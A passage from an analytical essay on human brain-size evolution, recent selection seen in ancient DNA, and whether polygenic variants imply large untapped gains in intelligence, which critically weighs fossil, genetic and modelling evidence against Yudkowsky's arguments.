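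Researchers disagree about what caused the steps. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* identifies a gradual trend with jumps at about 1.9 million years ago and 100,000 years ago. It links the first jump to a time when large lakes in East Africa repeatedly filled and dried up. Gingerich found no simple match between the turning points and the record of past environments.

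The explanation for the growth also depends on how hominins are divided into species. Du and colleagues attributed 88% of the growth to change within lineages when they recognised few species, but only 64% when they recognised more. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained species and the extinction of smaller-brained ones. Selection between individuals may explain little of this remainder, because a species can die out for reasons unrelated to its brain.

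Correcting for body size can also mislead, because the usual correction assumes a constant relationship between brain size and body size. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) studied 4,679 animal species in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* and found that brain size rises less steeply with body size in larger animals.

Some genetic variants affect both brain and body size, so selection for larger brains can also enlarge bodies. Grabowski (2016), in *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?*, estimates that this selection alone may account for the growth of both up to *Homo erectus*. If so, correcting for body size removes some of the brain growth that this selection produced.

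There is fairly good evidence that brain growth accelerated relative to body size. The evidence that brains grew in distinct steps depends more on how researchers group the skulls. None of these studies found that growth levelled off as brains approached the size of ours.

### Small brains, Neanderthals and recent shrinkage

Some hominins did not follow the trend toward larger brains. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of 465 to 610 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of around 430 ml and lived until about 50,000 years ago. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that *H. floresiensis* made sophisticated tools despite its small brain.

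Gingerich left both species out of the calculations because they belong to separate branches. This makes sense for tracing our own ancestry, but it means the series follows a lineage chosen because its brains ended up large. On other branches, brains stayed small or shrank, so a larger brain was not always a net advantage.

Neanderthals, also on a separate branch, evolved brains about as large as ours. Nelson (2016), in *The Obstetrical Dilemma*, calls their average of 1,435 ml the largest of any hominin. The fossil *Homo sapiens* in Miller and colleagues' table had slightly larger brains, but most people today have smaller ones. Püschel and colleagues found that Neanderthal brains grew over time, which suggests that growth continued on both branches after they separated. The survival of a species with a similar brain until about 40,000 years ago weakens Yudkowsky's argument from missing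 rivals.

Researchers disagree about whether human brains have shrunk recently. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues estimated that a decline began about 3,000 years ago, and suggested that it happened because people in complex societies could rely more on what others knew. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the skull data in 2022 and found no decline. They objected that more than half of the skulls came from the past century, which left few from the time of the supposed change. DeSilva's group replied that brains have become smaller since the last ice age, even if the date of the decline is uncertain.

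Gingerich's series also ends with a slight reduction, but mixing measurements can easily exaggerate it. One of Gingerich's modern samples has an average volume of 1,244 ml, 16% below the fossil average for *Homo sapiens*. That figure comes from brain weights, while the fossil figures measure the space inside the skull, which also contains fluid. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, puts endocranial volume at 5–10% more than brain volume, so the difference in method could account for up to about half of the apparent shrinkage.

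### The rate per generation

To compare this growth with what selection can do, we need to express it in standard deviations. Brain size varies among living people with a standard deviation of about 10% of the average. Suppose brains grew fourfold in five million years, or 200,000 generations. Then

growth per generation = ln(4) / 200,000 ≈ 0.000007

and dividing by 0.1 gives about 0.00007 standard deviations per generation. Gingerich's trend line through the last 3.2 million years gives a similar rate, about 0.0001.

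In the earlier example of a polygenic trait, people one standard deviation above average had 5% more children, and the trait rose by 0.01 standard deviations per generation. That is more than 140 times as fast as hominin brains grew. A fourfold increase in brain size is about 14 standard deviations. Selection on the 1,000 variants in that example could produce an increase this large in about 1,700 generations, or 43,000 years, even allowing for the variation that selection uses up.

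Constant selection would have to be very weak to produce brain growth as slow as the fossils show. If genetic variants explain 20% of the variation in brain size, people with brains one standard deviation larger than average would need to have only 0.035% more children than average people, or one extra child for every 2,900. Selection is unlikely to have stayed this weak and steady for five million years while climates, diets and social groups changed.

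Du and colleagues compared the fossils with typical measurements of selection in living species and also found that steady selection would have enlarged brains faster than the fossils show. They calculated that it would enlarge brains by a factor of 1.2 in 300,000 years, which is more than brains grew within lineages in all but one interval.

Their calculation probably understates the difference. It depends on *evolvability*, the genetic variance of a trait divided by the square of its average, which they put at 0.006%. A standard deviation of 10% of the average gives a total variance of 1% on this scale. If half of that is genetic, evolvability is 0.5%, about 80 times their figure. Selection of the strength they assume would then double brain size in about 500 generations.

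Although growth was slow, drift alone probably doesn't explain it. Du and colleagues cite research suggesting that hominin traits changed no faster than they could have by drift, but drift has no preferred direction. In a population of 10,000 with the genetic variance in the example, drift would typically change average brain size by about 2 standard deviations in 200,000 generations, whereas the fossils show an increase of about 14.

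### What long averages hide

Hominin brains may have grown quickly at times even though their average growth was slow. Suppose average brain size rises by one standard deviation in 100 generations, falls by 0.9 in the next 100, and then stays the same for 1,240. The net gain is 0.1 standard deviations in 1,440 generations, which matches the long-run rate, but growth in the first 100 generations is more than 140 times faster. The cycle takes 36,000 years, so fossils with dating errors of 100,000 years would show only a gentle rise.

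The disputed recent shrinkage would be such a reversal. If brains shrank by 10% in the last 10,000 years, they changed nearly 40 times faster than the long-run average, although poorer nutrition could have caused part of the change without any evolution.

Gingerich estimated the rate over a single generation by comparing every pair of dates in the series and extending the pattern down to very short intervals. He got 0.15 standard deviations per generation, which is over a thousand times the long-run rate and close to the typical figure from field studies of living species. This estimate is probably much too high, because the 233 skulls come from 98 dates. Many of the averages therefore depend on one or two individuals, and any two people differ by about one standard deviation on average even if nothing has evolved. When Gingerich grouped the skulls into 100,000-year intervals, the estimate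 fell to 0.009.

The two growth periods in Gingerich's series, which together lasted about 1.2 million years, are less affected by this problem. Even if all the growth since 3.2 million years ago took place in these periods, the rate was only about 0.0003 standard deviations per generation, roughly 1/36 of the rate in the example.

The speed at which selection can change a polygenic trait therefore did not limit the long-run pace of brain growth. Some improvements in how brains work may still have had to wait for rare mutations in a particular order, and measurements of brain volume can't show whether they did. But for brain size, the time a step took is a poor measure of how much selection it required, since a step that took 1.8 million years may have needed no more selection than could happen in 50,000.

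### Costs and changing benefits

Du and colleagues suggest that populations adapted quickly to whatever brain size was best at the time, and that the best size rose slowly and unevenly. This fits Yudkowsky's point that a brain grows only while extra energy spent on it increases reproduction more than the same energy spent elsewhere in the body. The pace of brain growth would then depend on the costs and benefits of a larger brain.

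The most obvious drawback of a larger brain is the energy it uses. The brain takes about a fifth of the body's energy supply although, according to Nelson, it makes up only 2% of an adult's weight. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses an estimate of 313 megajoules per kilogram per year to maintain brain tissue, about ten times the figure for most of the body. A 1.3 kg brain would therefore need about 270 kilocalories a day.

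Larger brains also make pregnancy harder, though biologists disagree about why. On the traditional view, walking upright kept the pelvis narrow, so babies had to be born early, while their heads could still fit through it. Nelson objects that there is no evidence that efficient walking requires a narrow pelvis, and that human pregnancies are longer than expected for a primate of our size. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth proposes instead that birth happens when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply. A wider pelvis would help only if the traditional view is right.

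Large brains also slow children's bodily growth. McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that human development prioritizes brain growth over growth in the rest of the body, which leaves children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer than other young apes.

The benefits may have changed as well. Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd proposed a feedback loop in which helpless babies need intelligent parents, intelligent parents need large brains, and large brains require earlier births, which make babies more helpless. In their model the loop can also run the other way, towards smaller brains and longer pregnancies, so it can't explain by itself why our ancestors' brains grew. Dunbar emphasises group size. Among primates, larger brains are associated with living in large groups as a defence against predators, and only species that ate more fruit could support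 much brain growth.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model to compare such explanations. In the model, a female divides her energy at each age among her brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain gives her skills that she uses to get more energy. She may face four kinds of challenge: finding food alone, finding it with a partner, outwitting another individual, or joining a partner to outwit another pair. The model calculates the division of energy that leads to the most offspring.

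In the model, brains and bodies of human size evolved when 60% of the challenges were ecological, 30% were cooperative and 10% involved competition between groups. Cooperation alone favoured smaller brains, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Competition between individuals could start an arms race, but the resulting brains needed too much energy to remain at a human size. This counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion that selection on brains intensified because humans were competing with one another. But the percentages are settings that make the model match human brains and bodies, and nobody has measured them in real hominins.

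For large brains to evolve, the benefits of learning also had to diminish only weakly as people gained skills. If each new skill soon adds little to the energy a person can obtain, a long childhood of learning isn't worthwhile. González-Forero suggests that culture could keep the benefits high, because skilled adults can continue learning from others. If so, the fitness return on cognition depended partly on how much knowledge a population had accumulated, which could have risen slowly and sometimes fallen.

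The 2024 model follows evolution through time. Under conditions that favour human-sized brains, average brain weight rises from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg. González-Forero found that selection favoured fertility, with no direct selection for brain size. Brains grew because mutations that increased brain growth also increased fertility later in life.

This contradicts Grabowski's conclusion that strong selection for larger brains drove their growth, largely because the assumptions differ. Grabowski considered only selection on brain and body size. In González-Forero's model, survival is constant and only reproductive tissue directly affects the number of offspring, so direct selection on the brain is impossible. Larger brains still help individuals obtain the energy for reproduction, so the finding is compatible with intelligence having been very useful.

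González-Forero supposes that each mutation takes 500 generations to reach fixation, so 300 of the model's steps correspond to about 3.4 million years, which appears to match the actual timing too. The model also assumes that individuals reproduce by cloning and that mutations are rare. In a sexual population, many variants can spread at once, so the match does not show that brain growth needed millions of years.

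### Brain volume, ability and stone tools

We could infer only a little about cognitive ability even from a perfect record of brain size. Nelson cites a review of many studies in which brain volume and intelligence correlated at 0.24 among living people. Differences in volume therefore account for only about 6% of the variation in intelligence. On average, someone whose brain is 10% larger scores about 3.6 IQ points higher.

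Extending this relationship to the growth from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, about 4.2 standard deviations, would give a gain of only 15 points. Differences among people today need not have the same causes as differences between species, so this is not a reasonable estimate of how clever *Homo erectus* was. But it shows how little we can infer about ability from volume. The gain could have been much larger if the brain's organisation also improved.

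Comparing species is no easier. Some whales have brains at least seven times as large as ours. Among primates, total brain size predicts performance on cognitive tests better than brain size relative to the body. Nelson thinks the number of neurons is the most reasonable measure, and humans, like other primates, have more neurons than brain volume alone would suggest. Miller and colleagues found that our neocortex is about as large as expected for a primate with a brain of our size. This fits the view that the human brain is mostly an enlarged primate brain, but we can't tell from the size of its parts how well they work together.

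Stone tools are more direct evidence than brain size of what hominins could do, and changes in toolmaking do not closely match changes in brain size. Du and colleagues note that hominins may have made stone tools well before *Homo habilis*. The oldest known tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, when hominin brains were about the size of an ape's. Handaxes appeared about 1.8 million years ago, during the first period of growth in Gingerich's series, and hominins kept making them for more than a million years. Toolmaking has changed enormously in the last 10,000 years without any increase in brain size.

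Tools therefore show only the minimum that their makers could do. A group may have been able to make better tools but never invented them, or may have lost a technique when the few people who knew it died. Wooden tools, which rarely survive, may have required as much skill as stone ones. The archaeological record confirms that hominins became more capable over time, but we cannot use it to measure whether later gains in cognition were larger or smaller than earlier ones.

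## What does ancient DNA show about recent selection on cognition?

Ancient DNA is more direct evidence of evolution than skulls or stone tools, because geneticists can use it to follow particular variants through time. But it covers only a short period. The largest study goes back 18,000 years, and hominin brains reached their present size long before that. Over the last 10,000 years, variants associated today with higher scores on intelligence tests became more common in Europe and the Middle East, but nobody knows what those variants did for the people who carried them.

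### How to tell selection from migration

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, April 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people, including new data for 10,016 of them, and 6,438 living people. West Eurasia here means Europe and the neighbouring parts of the Middle East.

Migration is the main difficulty in detecting selection. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas spread across Europe and contributed 40% to 80% of the DNA of later populations. This changed the frequency of almost every variant, whether or not it was useful. David Reich, the study's senior author, compares ancient Europe to an archipelago in a later Dwarkesh Podcast episode, *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*. Small populations in places such as Britain, Hungary and Italy were each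 relatively isolated for a few hundred years between migrations. If a variant became slightly more common in most of them, selection is a better explanation than chance.

The researchers turned this idea into an equation, which they fitted to each of 9.7 million variants:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + s × t + g

Here p is the variant's frequency in a person's population, t is the date the person lived, and a is a constant. The term g adjusts for ancestry, using the person's genetic similarity to everyone else in the data. If the date still helps predict the frequency after this adjustment, then s, the strength of selection, is not zero.

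The usual threshold for statistical significance would have produced too many false positives, so the team used a stricter one. Variants with stronger signs of selection were more likely to affect some trait in living people, until this likelihood levelled off, and the team set the threshold at that point. The pattern did not appear in simulated populations without a steady direction of selection.

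At that threshold, Akbari and colleagues found 479 regions of the genome with a more than 99% probability of selection. No earlier study of ancient DNA from that part of the world had found more than 21. Outside a group of immune genes called HLA, only 18 of 38 previously reported regions passed the new test, mostly because the older methods had not fully allowed for migration.

The team estimates that selection affected at least 3,800 regions, most of which it cannot yet identify with confidence. Even so, steady selection accounts for only about 2% of the change in variant frequencies. The rest comes from drift, migration and selection in changing directions.

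### How far a typical variant could spread

Outside the HLA genes, the median strength of selection was 0.86%. The equation uses time steps of two generations, so one copy of a typical variant gave its carrier an advantage of about 0.43% per generation. At that strength, a variant's frequency would rise from 10% to about 38% in 400 generations, or 11,600 years at the study's figure of 29 years per generation.

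A new mutation with the same advantage would have less than a 1% chance of reaching fixation. In a population of 10,000, it would need about 4,300 generations, or 125,000 years, to do so. If 0.86% were the advantage from a single copy, the existing variant would reach 78% in 400 generations, and the new mutation would need about 2,100 generations to reach fixation. In either case, farming began far too recently for a typical new mutation to have spread to everyone since then.

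The median also overstates the typical strength of selection across the genome, because the study could detect only the strongest cases.

### Why hard sweeps are still rare

Many geneticists had concluded that human evolution slowed down long ago. In *Humans Haven't Stopped Evolving* (Brouillette, 2026), Reich says they had pictured humans reaching some kind of optimum a few hundred thousand years ago. One reason was that living populations have few large genetic differences. The ancestors of Europeans and East Asians separated 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, or about 1,500 to 2,000 generations. In 1,500 generations, a variant with a steady advantage of 0.43% per copy would rise from a frequency of 10% to over 98%. Yet almost no variants are present in everyone in one of these populations and absent from everyone in the other.

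Sweeps that reached all of humanity are also hard to find. After a hard sweep, everybody has inherited the same stretch of DNA from one fairly recent ancestor. In 2016 Swapan Mallick, Reich and colleagues searched for stretches that nearly all living people had inherited from an ancestor who lived in the last 100,000 to 200,000 years. According to Reich, they found none with a shared ancestor more recent than 400,000 to 500,000 years ago. So the spread of beads, cave art and new kinds of tools between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago probably did not depend on one new mutation that everybody came to share. Small changes in the frequency of many existing variants could still have contributed.

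The Infinitesimal's *Where are the recent selective sweeps?*, written before the 2026 study, quotes the geneticist Jonathan Pritchard's judgement that strong hard sweeps have been rare for about 200,000 years. The exceptions tend to involve a single protein with an unusually important role, such as the enzyme that digests milk sugar.

Population mixing may have hidden some sweeps. If a mutation reached everybody in one ancient population, which then mixed with others that lacked it, the mutation would no longer look fixed. EastMojo's *Ancient DNA reveals a hidden history of human adaptation* (2022) describes a search for such cases in more than a thousand ancient genomes. The resulting paper, *Ancient human genomes uncover historical hard sweeps* (2022), reports sweeps in the ancestral populations of modern Europeans. This is evidence that hard sweeps were more common locally than living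 people's DNA suggests, but not that more of them spread through our whole species.

Akbari and colleagues argue that recent selection could be so common yet leave so few fixed differences mainly because selection on a variant changes over time. One variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3%. It may have spread because it protected people against something else, then declined once tuberculosis became widespread.

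The ages of the variants also suggest that selection was inconsistent. About a third of the favoured variants were the original form of the DNA rather than the mutated one. Another third were mutations roughly ten times older than they would be if selection had always favoured them at the measured strength. At most a third could be new mutations that selection favoured from the start. Recent selection therefore acted mainly on variants already present in the population (standing variation), and Yudkowsky's fixation formulas are least relevant to that process.

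### The hundredfold acceleration

Yudkowsky cited a 2007 claim that human evolution sped up about a hundredfold, which came from the DNA of living people. When selection makes a variant common quickly, a long stretch of neighbouring DNA spreads with it, because reshuffling has had little time to break up the stretch. *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), by John Hawks and colleagues, used this pattern to find variants under recent selection and estimate their ages.

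Samples from West Africa, Europe and East Asia each contained more than 2,000 such variants. In *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, Hawks explains that this implied about one adaptive substitution every two years. Humans and chimpanzees have had about 12 million years of separate evolution, counting six million on each branch, so at that rate selection would have fixed about six million differences between them. Their proteins differ at only about 40,000 places. Hawks concluded that the recent rate must be about a hundred times the earlier one, and attributed the increase to population growth, since more people produce more mutations.

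Hawks welcomes the 2026 study as confirmation in *How human evolution has been speeding up*. The study does support an acceleration, since selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age, which began about 5,000 years ago, than in earlier periods. But it does not estimate a hundredfold increase, and new mutations can explain at most a third of the variants it found.

Reich also doubts that population size was the cause. A variant with an advantage of half a percent or more spreads reliably even in a population of 10,000. Variants weak enough to need a much larger population would take hundreds of thousands of years to become common. He thinks the cause was a change in how people lived, as they crowded together with one another and their animals.

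However, Reich probably understates the importance of mutation supply when he says that a million people produce every possible mutation within a few generations. He estimates that each person has about 30 new mutations. A million people would then have 30 million across three billion DNA letters, so any particular letter would mutate about once every 100 generations. Population growth could therefore have helped when an adaptation required one specific mutation.

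The evidence that selection accelerated is weaker for cognition than for immunity. The increase in selection on behavioural traits as a group was only just significant at the 5% level, and psychiatric traits showed no increase. We therefore can't use Hawks's hundredfold figure to estimate how much selection on the brain increased.

### Scores moved although individual variants did not stand out

The researchers then asked whether the variants that affect a trait today had changed in frequency together. They calculated polygenic scores for the ancient people using 563 sets of results from genome-wide association studies. They ran two other tests, one that used only the direction of each variant's effect and one that compared effects with selection strength variant by variant. Forty-four sets passed all three tests. The table gives some of the estimated changes due to selection, in standard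 deviations of the score among living people.

| Score for | Change over 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 |

The results for cognition seem to conflict with those for individual variants. Selected variants explained 5.7 times as much of the variation in blood and immune traits as comparable variants did. The ratio was 1.2 for behavioural traits (statistically indistinguishable from 1) and 1.0 for psychiatric traits. From these figures alone, you might conclude that selection had not acted on behaviour.

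This is because behavioural traits depend on more variants with smaller effects. Suppose a score consists of 1,000 variants of equal effect, each at a frequency of 50%. Its standard deviation is about 22 copies, so a rise of 0.74 standard deviations requires about 17 extra favourable copies out of 2,000. Each variant's frequency needs to rise only from 50% to 50.8%. Over 10,000 years, that takes an advantage of about 0.01% per copy. This is roughly a ninth of the study's typical standard error for a single variant and 1/300 of the advantage in Yudkowsky's example.

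In a population of 10,000, drift would typically change each variant's frequency about eight times as much as selection does, but shift the whole score by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

The data fit this explanation. The signal for lighter skin disappeared only when the researchers removed the 79 regions that contributed most, and one gene supplied about half of the change. For intelligence, income and schooling, they had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions.

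The selection was also weak. For the intelligence score to rise by 0.74 standard deviations in 345 generations, people who scored one standard deviation above average needed to have only about 0.2% more children than average, or about one extra child for every 470.

### How well the result survives checks

Geneticists have good reason to distrust small coordinated shifts. Several earlier studies reported that selection had made northern Europeans taller, but later work traced much of that signal to differences in ancestry. Akbari and colleagues therefore tested their method on height. They found a highly significant change, but it was no longer significant once they adjusted for ancestry.

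The most persuasive check used East Asian data on schooling. On all three tests, variants' effects in East Asia matched their history in Europe, and chance alone would produce each result less than 1 time in 10,000. This match would not be expected if the original result came from failing to correct fully for European ancestry, because the two regions' patterns of ancestry are unrelated.

A check with family-based data, which come from much smaller samples, was less decisive. Chance alone would produce results at least as strong as those of the three schooling tests between 1.6% and 2.9% of the time. Each result would be significant on its own, but none meets the stricter standard applied to the main results. The check therefore supports the result but doesn't establish it independently.

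Both checks concerned schooling, which depends on many traits besides cognitive ability. When the researchers divided the genetic influences on schooling into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, they found that the scores for both had risen, but could not tell which had risen more. They found no sign of selection on variants that affect brain volume. The variants that raise the scores for intelligence, income and schooling overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection could have acted on metabolism or on something else that nobody has measured.

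### When selection peaked and why intelligence was not maximised

Reich's team repeated the analysis using a moving 2,000-year window. Selection on the intelligence score was strongest between about 5,000 and 2,000 years ago. Reich gives a rate of about two standard deviations per 10,000 years for the period from 4,000 to 2,000 years ago, or 0.4 standard deviations over that period. The team found almost no selection in either direction over the last 2,000 years.

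The intelligence score was rising fastest about 3,000 years ago, around when brains might have started to shrink. This fits poorly with DeSilva and colleagues' explanation for the possible shrinkage, that people in complex societies needed less intelligence of their own.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why evolution had not already maximised intelligence, since hunter-gatherers needed it to find food, build shelters and remember much about plants and animals. Reich replied that modern societies place unusual value on intelligence, whereas the Bible and Homer praise strength, courage, piety or beauty. But Patel pointed out that much of the Old Testament dates from the period when selection on the score was strongest. What people admired may therefore be a poor guide to what helped them leave descendants.

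Reich's other suggestion fits the genetics better. Parents can have many children and invest little in each, or have fewer and invest more, and the better strategy depends on conditions. A 2017 study found that the genetic score for schooling fell in Iceland during the past century. Reich puts the fall at about 0.1 standard deviations, some 16 times as fast as the long-term rise in West Eurasia. The score is closely related to women's age at first birth, and Reich says the Icelandic result disappears after adjustment for that age. Selection may have acted on something like planning or willingness to wait, which also happens to affect test results and schooling today.

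Reich expects that selection could push intelligence, like height, well beyond its present average, but that this would probably make some other traits worse. He calls these explanations speculative, and the study did not test them, but they are possible reasons why the fitness return on cognition could change direction within a few thousand years.

### A modern score is not an ancient ability

Intelligence tests, salaries and schools did not exist for most of the period. The psychologist Turkheimer (2026), in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence*, calls educational attainment a "completely meaningless concept" for that time. *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, from Reich's own institution, the Broad Institute, also warns that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter. A variant's effect can depend on diet, disease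 and upbringing, so the same DNA might have had a different effect on a Bronze Age farmer than on someone today.

The polygenic score in Savage and colleagues' 2018 study predicts about 5% of the variation in intelligence, so it correlates with test results at about 0.22. Among living people, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations in such a score predicts a difference of about 2.5 IQ points. Treating a standard deviation of the score as a standard deviation of IQ would give 11 points instead. Some people on internet forums have made this mistake in claiming that average IQ in Europe rose from about 70 to 100 in 9,000 years. Variants missing from the score may have changed too, so 2.5 points is not an estimate of the whole genetic change, but the data provide no basis for a 30-point rise.

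A rise from 70 to 100 would be two standard deviations, well over twice what the researchers attribute to selection, so the claim probably includes the effects of migration. Reich says that European hunter-gatherers' scores were about three standard deviations below the modern average, while those of the early farmers who largely replaced them were close to it. Such comparisons are unreliable because scores lose accuracy between genetically distant populations, and the ancient populations that contributed to modern Europeans were as genetically different from one another as Europeans and East Asians are now.

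Bird (2025), in *Not so Fst*, raised this objection to earlier comparisons of cognitive scores between populations, and also criticized them for including no formal test for selection. Akbari and colleagues did test for selection, by looking for change after allowing for differences in ancestry. This makes their trend more credible than the raw gap between hunter-gatherers and farmers, though the test doesn't show what the score meant in the past.

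The study does not support ranking populations, ancient or living, because it tracks change within one region and does not compare that region's people with anyone else. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) describes how writers have used the study to claim innate differences in intelligence between races, and argues that family-based studies and tests of how well scores transfer between populations undermine that claim. There is also no reason to think that this kind of selection happened only in West Eurasia. Akbari told Live Science (*Human evolution didn't slow down we were just missing the signal*) that the team's study of people with East Asian ancestry had found similar patterns.

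## Do the remaining variants show that humans could be far more intelligent?

Thousands of genetic variants that raise intelligence test scores are common but not universal, so everyone carries many of the less favourable versions. Someone who carried only the favourable ones might be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. The physicist Stephen Hsu makes this argument in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). He thinks some possible genomes would produce people as far beyond John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond the average person. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), by the bloggers GeneSmith and kman, similarly argues that the human gene pool has "untapped genetic potential".

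If the remaining variants could make humans far more intelligent, evolution left large gains unused. That would seem to support Yudkowsky's view that intelligence did not become much harder to improve as it approached the human level.

### Adding up the variants

In the earlier example, 1,000 variants each have a frequency of 50% and add 0.02 standard deviations per copy. The average person carries 1,000 favourable copies out of a possible 2,000. Supplying the other 1,000 would add 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 standard deviations, or 300 IQ points. Nobody has such a genome, because the chance of inheriting all 2,000 favourable copies is one in 2^2000, a number with more than 600 digits.

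More generally, if N equally strong variants at 50% frequency together explain a share V of a trait's variance, the best possible genome is

√(2 × V × N)

standard deviations above the average. With 1,000 variants that explain 20% of the variance, this gives 20. With 10,000 variants that explain the same 20%, it gives 63, or about 950 IQ points. The maximum rises as the variants get weaker, because variance depends on the square of each effect while the total gain depends on the effect itself.

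Hsu uses a simpler version, √N, which gives 100 standard deviations for 10,000 variants. The figure is lower if the unfavourable versions are rare, because people have fewer to replace. In another of Hsu's examples, the average person has 1,000 unfavourable variants out of 10,000, and having 100 fewer raises ability by three standard deviations, so removing all 1,000 would add about 30 standard deviations.

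Height shows why we can't take these totals literally. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard deviation of around 4 cm for a genetic score built from about 12,000 places in the genome. If all the variants were equally strong and at 50% frequency, each height-increasing copy would add about half a millimetre. The average person would lack 12,000 of these copies, and supplying them would add 6.2 metres. That person would be nearly 8 metres tall, with bones carrying almost five times the normal load per square centimetre. The shortest genome would produce a person of about minus 4.5 metres, which is impossible. If the height-increasing variants had a frequency of 90% instead, the tallest genome would still produce a person of about 3.8 metres.

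People could certainly be taller on average than they are now, but we can't work out by how much from the summed effects of the remaining variants. For intelligence, we don't even know what would set a limit the way bones do for height. The IQ scale is also a problem because scores are based on how people rank against each other. On a bell curve, only about one person in 10^88 would have an IQ of 400, so no test could establish what that score meant.

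### Selecting and editing embryos

The practical proposals are more modest. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) considered whether parents using IVF could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* extends this work and estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would add no more than about 9 IQ points, if common variants explain a third of the variance in test scores. Embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variance of the whole population, and the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the gain is 1.54 × √(0.33/2) × 15.

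Selecting from more embryos soon adds little, because very lucky combinations of variants are rare. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates gains of 6 IQ points from ten embryos, 10.5 from a hundred and 12 from five hundred. Editing would avoid this problem by changing chosen variants directly. The post estimates that 500 edits would add about 50 points, a figure revised to about 85 in a later discussion after two mistakes were corrected. Nobody can yet make so many edits safely, and for most of the variants geneticists have not confirmed which DNA letter causes the effect.

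At least one company already lets parents choose embryos based on predicted cognitive ability, according to USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*. Even if these predictions prove accurate, we will learn little from them about genomes 20 standard deviations above average, because choosing among embryos almost always produces a child within the normal human range.

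### Why the variants have not spread or disappeared

The room for improvement depends on why these variants still exist. There are five main explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Why variation persists | What it implies about headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation balanced by selection | Harmful mutations arise as fast as selection removes them | Removing them would help until none were left |
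| Selection for an intermediate value | Raising the trait helps people below the best value and harms those above it | Ability could rise, but reproduction would suffer under the conditions that set the value |
| Trade-offs | A variant that helps one trait harms another | It depends on whether the harm still matters |
| Effects too small for selection | Drift determines how common each variant is | Many gains may have no hidden cost |
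| Recently changed conditions | Selection has not had time to act | Gains are available that used to be useless or harmful |

Mutation explains rare, damaging variants well. If a harmful mutation arises once in every 100 million copies and each copy reduces reproduction by 0.1%, its frequency settles at about one in 100,000. The 26 genes described earlier fit this pattern, but rare, damaging variants account for far less of the variance in cognitive performance than common variants do.

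Hsu expected the rarer version of a common variant to lower ability too. Consistent with this, pairs of low scorers in his data differed at more places in the genome than pairs of high scorers did. But the data came from only a few thousand people and were very noisy. When a participant in the online debate plotted results from larger studies, the rarer versions raised scores about as often as they lowered them, even at frequencies below 1%. This is hard to explain if most rarer versions are harmful mutations that selection is removing.

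Selection for an intermediate value fits that symmetry better. It can also noticeably affect how many children people have while acting only very weakly on each variant. Suppose people two standard deviations from the best value have 10% fewer children. If a variant adds 0.02 standard deviations, selection against the rarer version is at most about 0.001% per copy. In a population of 10,000, drift would largely determine the variant's frequency, so the second and fourth explanations would both be true.

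There is some evidence that large changes are harmful. Visscher and colleagues report that variants with large effects on a wide range of traits tend to be rare, which suggests that selection removes them. Selection may do so because intermediate trait values are best or because the variants have harmful side effects. In the ancient DNA results, the intelligence score rose for several thousand years and then stopped rising. This is consistent with a change in the best value, but also with selection on a related trait.

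The *APOE* variant that lowers cognitive function in old age is a well-known example of a trade-off. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, note that it also reduces diarrhoea in childhood and may protect the developing brain. *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) makes a broader objection of this kind to Hsu, comparing the ideal genome to a car that might be fast but that nobody would want to drive, because its designer chose every part for speed, including the seats and the steering.

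*How to Make Superbabies* replies that the genetic correlations between most diseases are only 0–5%, and that most of the larger ones are positive, so reducing one risk usually reduces others slightly. This is reasonable evidence against large, general tradeoffs involving known diseases. But a correlation near zero can arise when half of the variants help both traits and half help one but harm the other. The tradeoffs that affected selection may also have involved infections, famine or fertility in conditions that no modern study can observe.

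Some of the variation probably also exists because conditions have changed. Formal mathematics and reading, for instance, are too recent for selection to have spread most of the variants that help with them to everyone.

Whichever explanation matters most, the surviving variation is evidence that selection for higher ability was not both strong and steady in the recent past. Selection as strong as in the earlier example would have made most of the favourable variants universal within about 250,000 years. So the fitness return on cognition was probably smaller than in that example, or changed direction, but the cognitive return could have been high or low.

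### The Algernon argument

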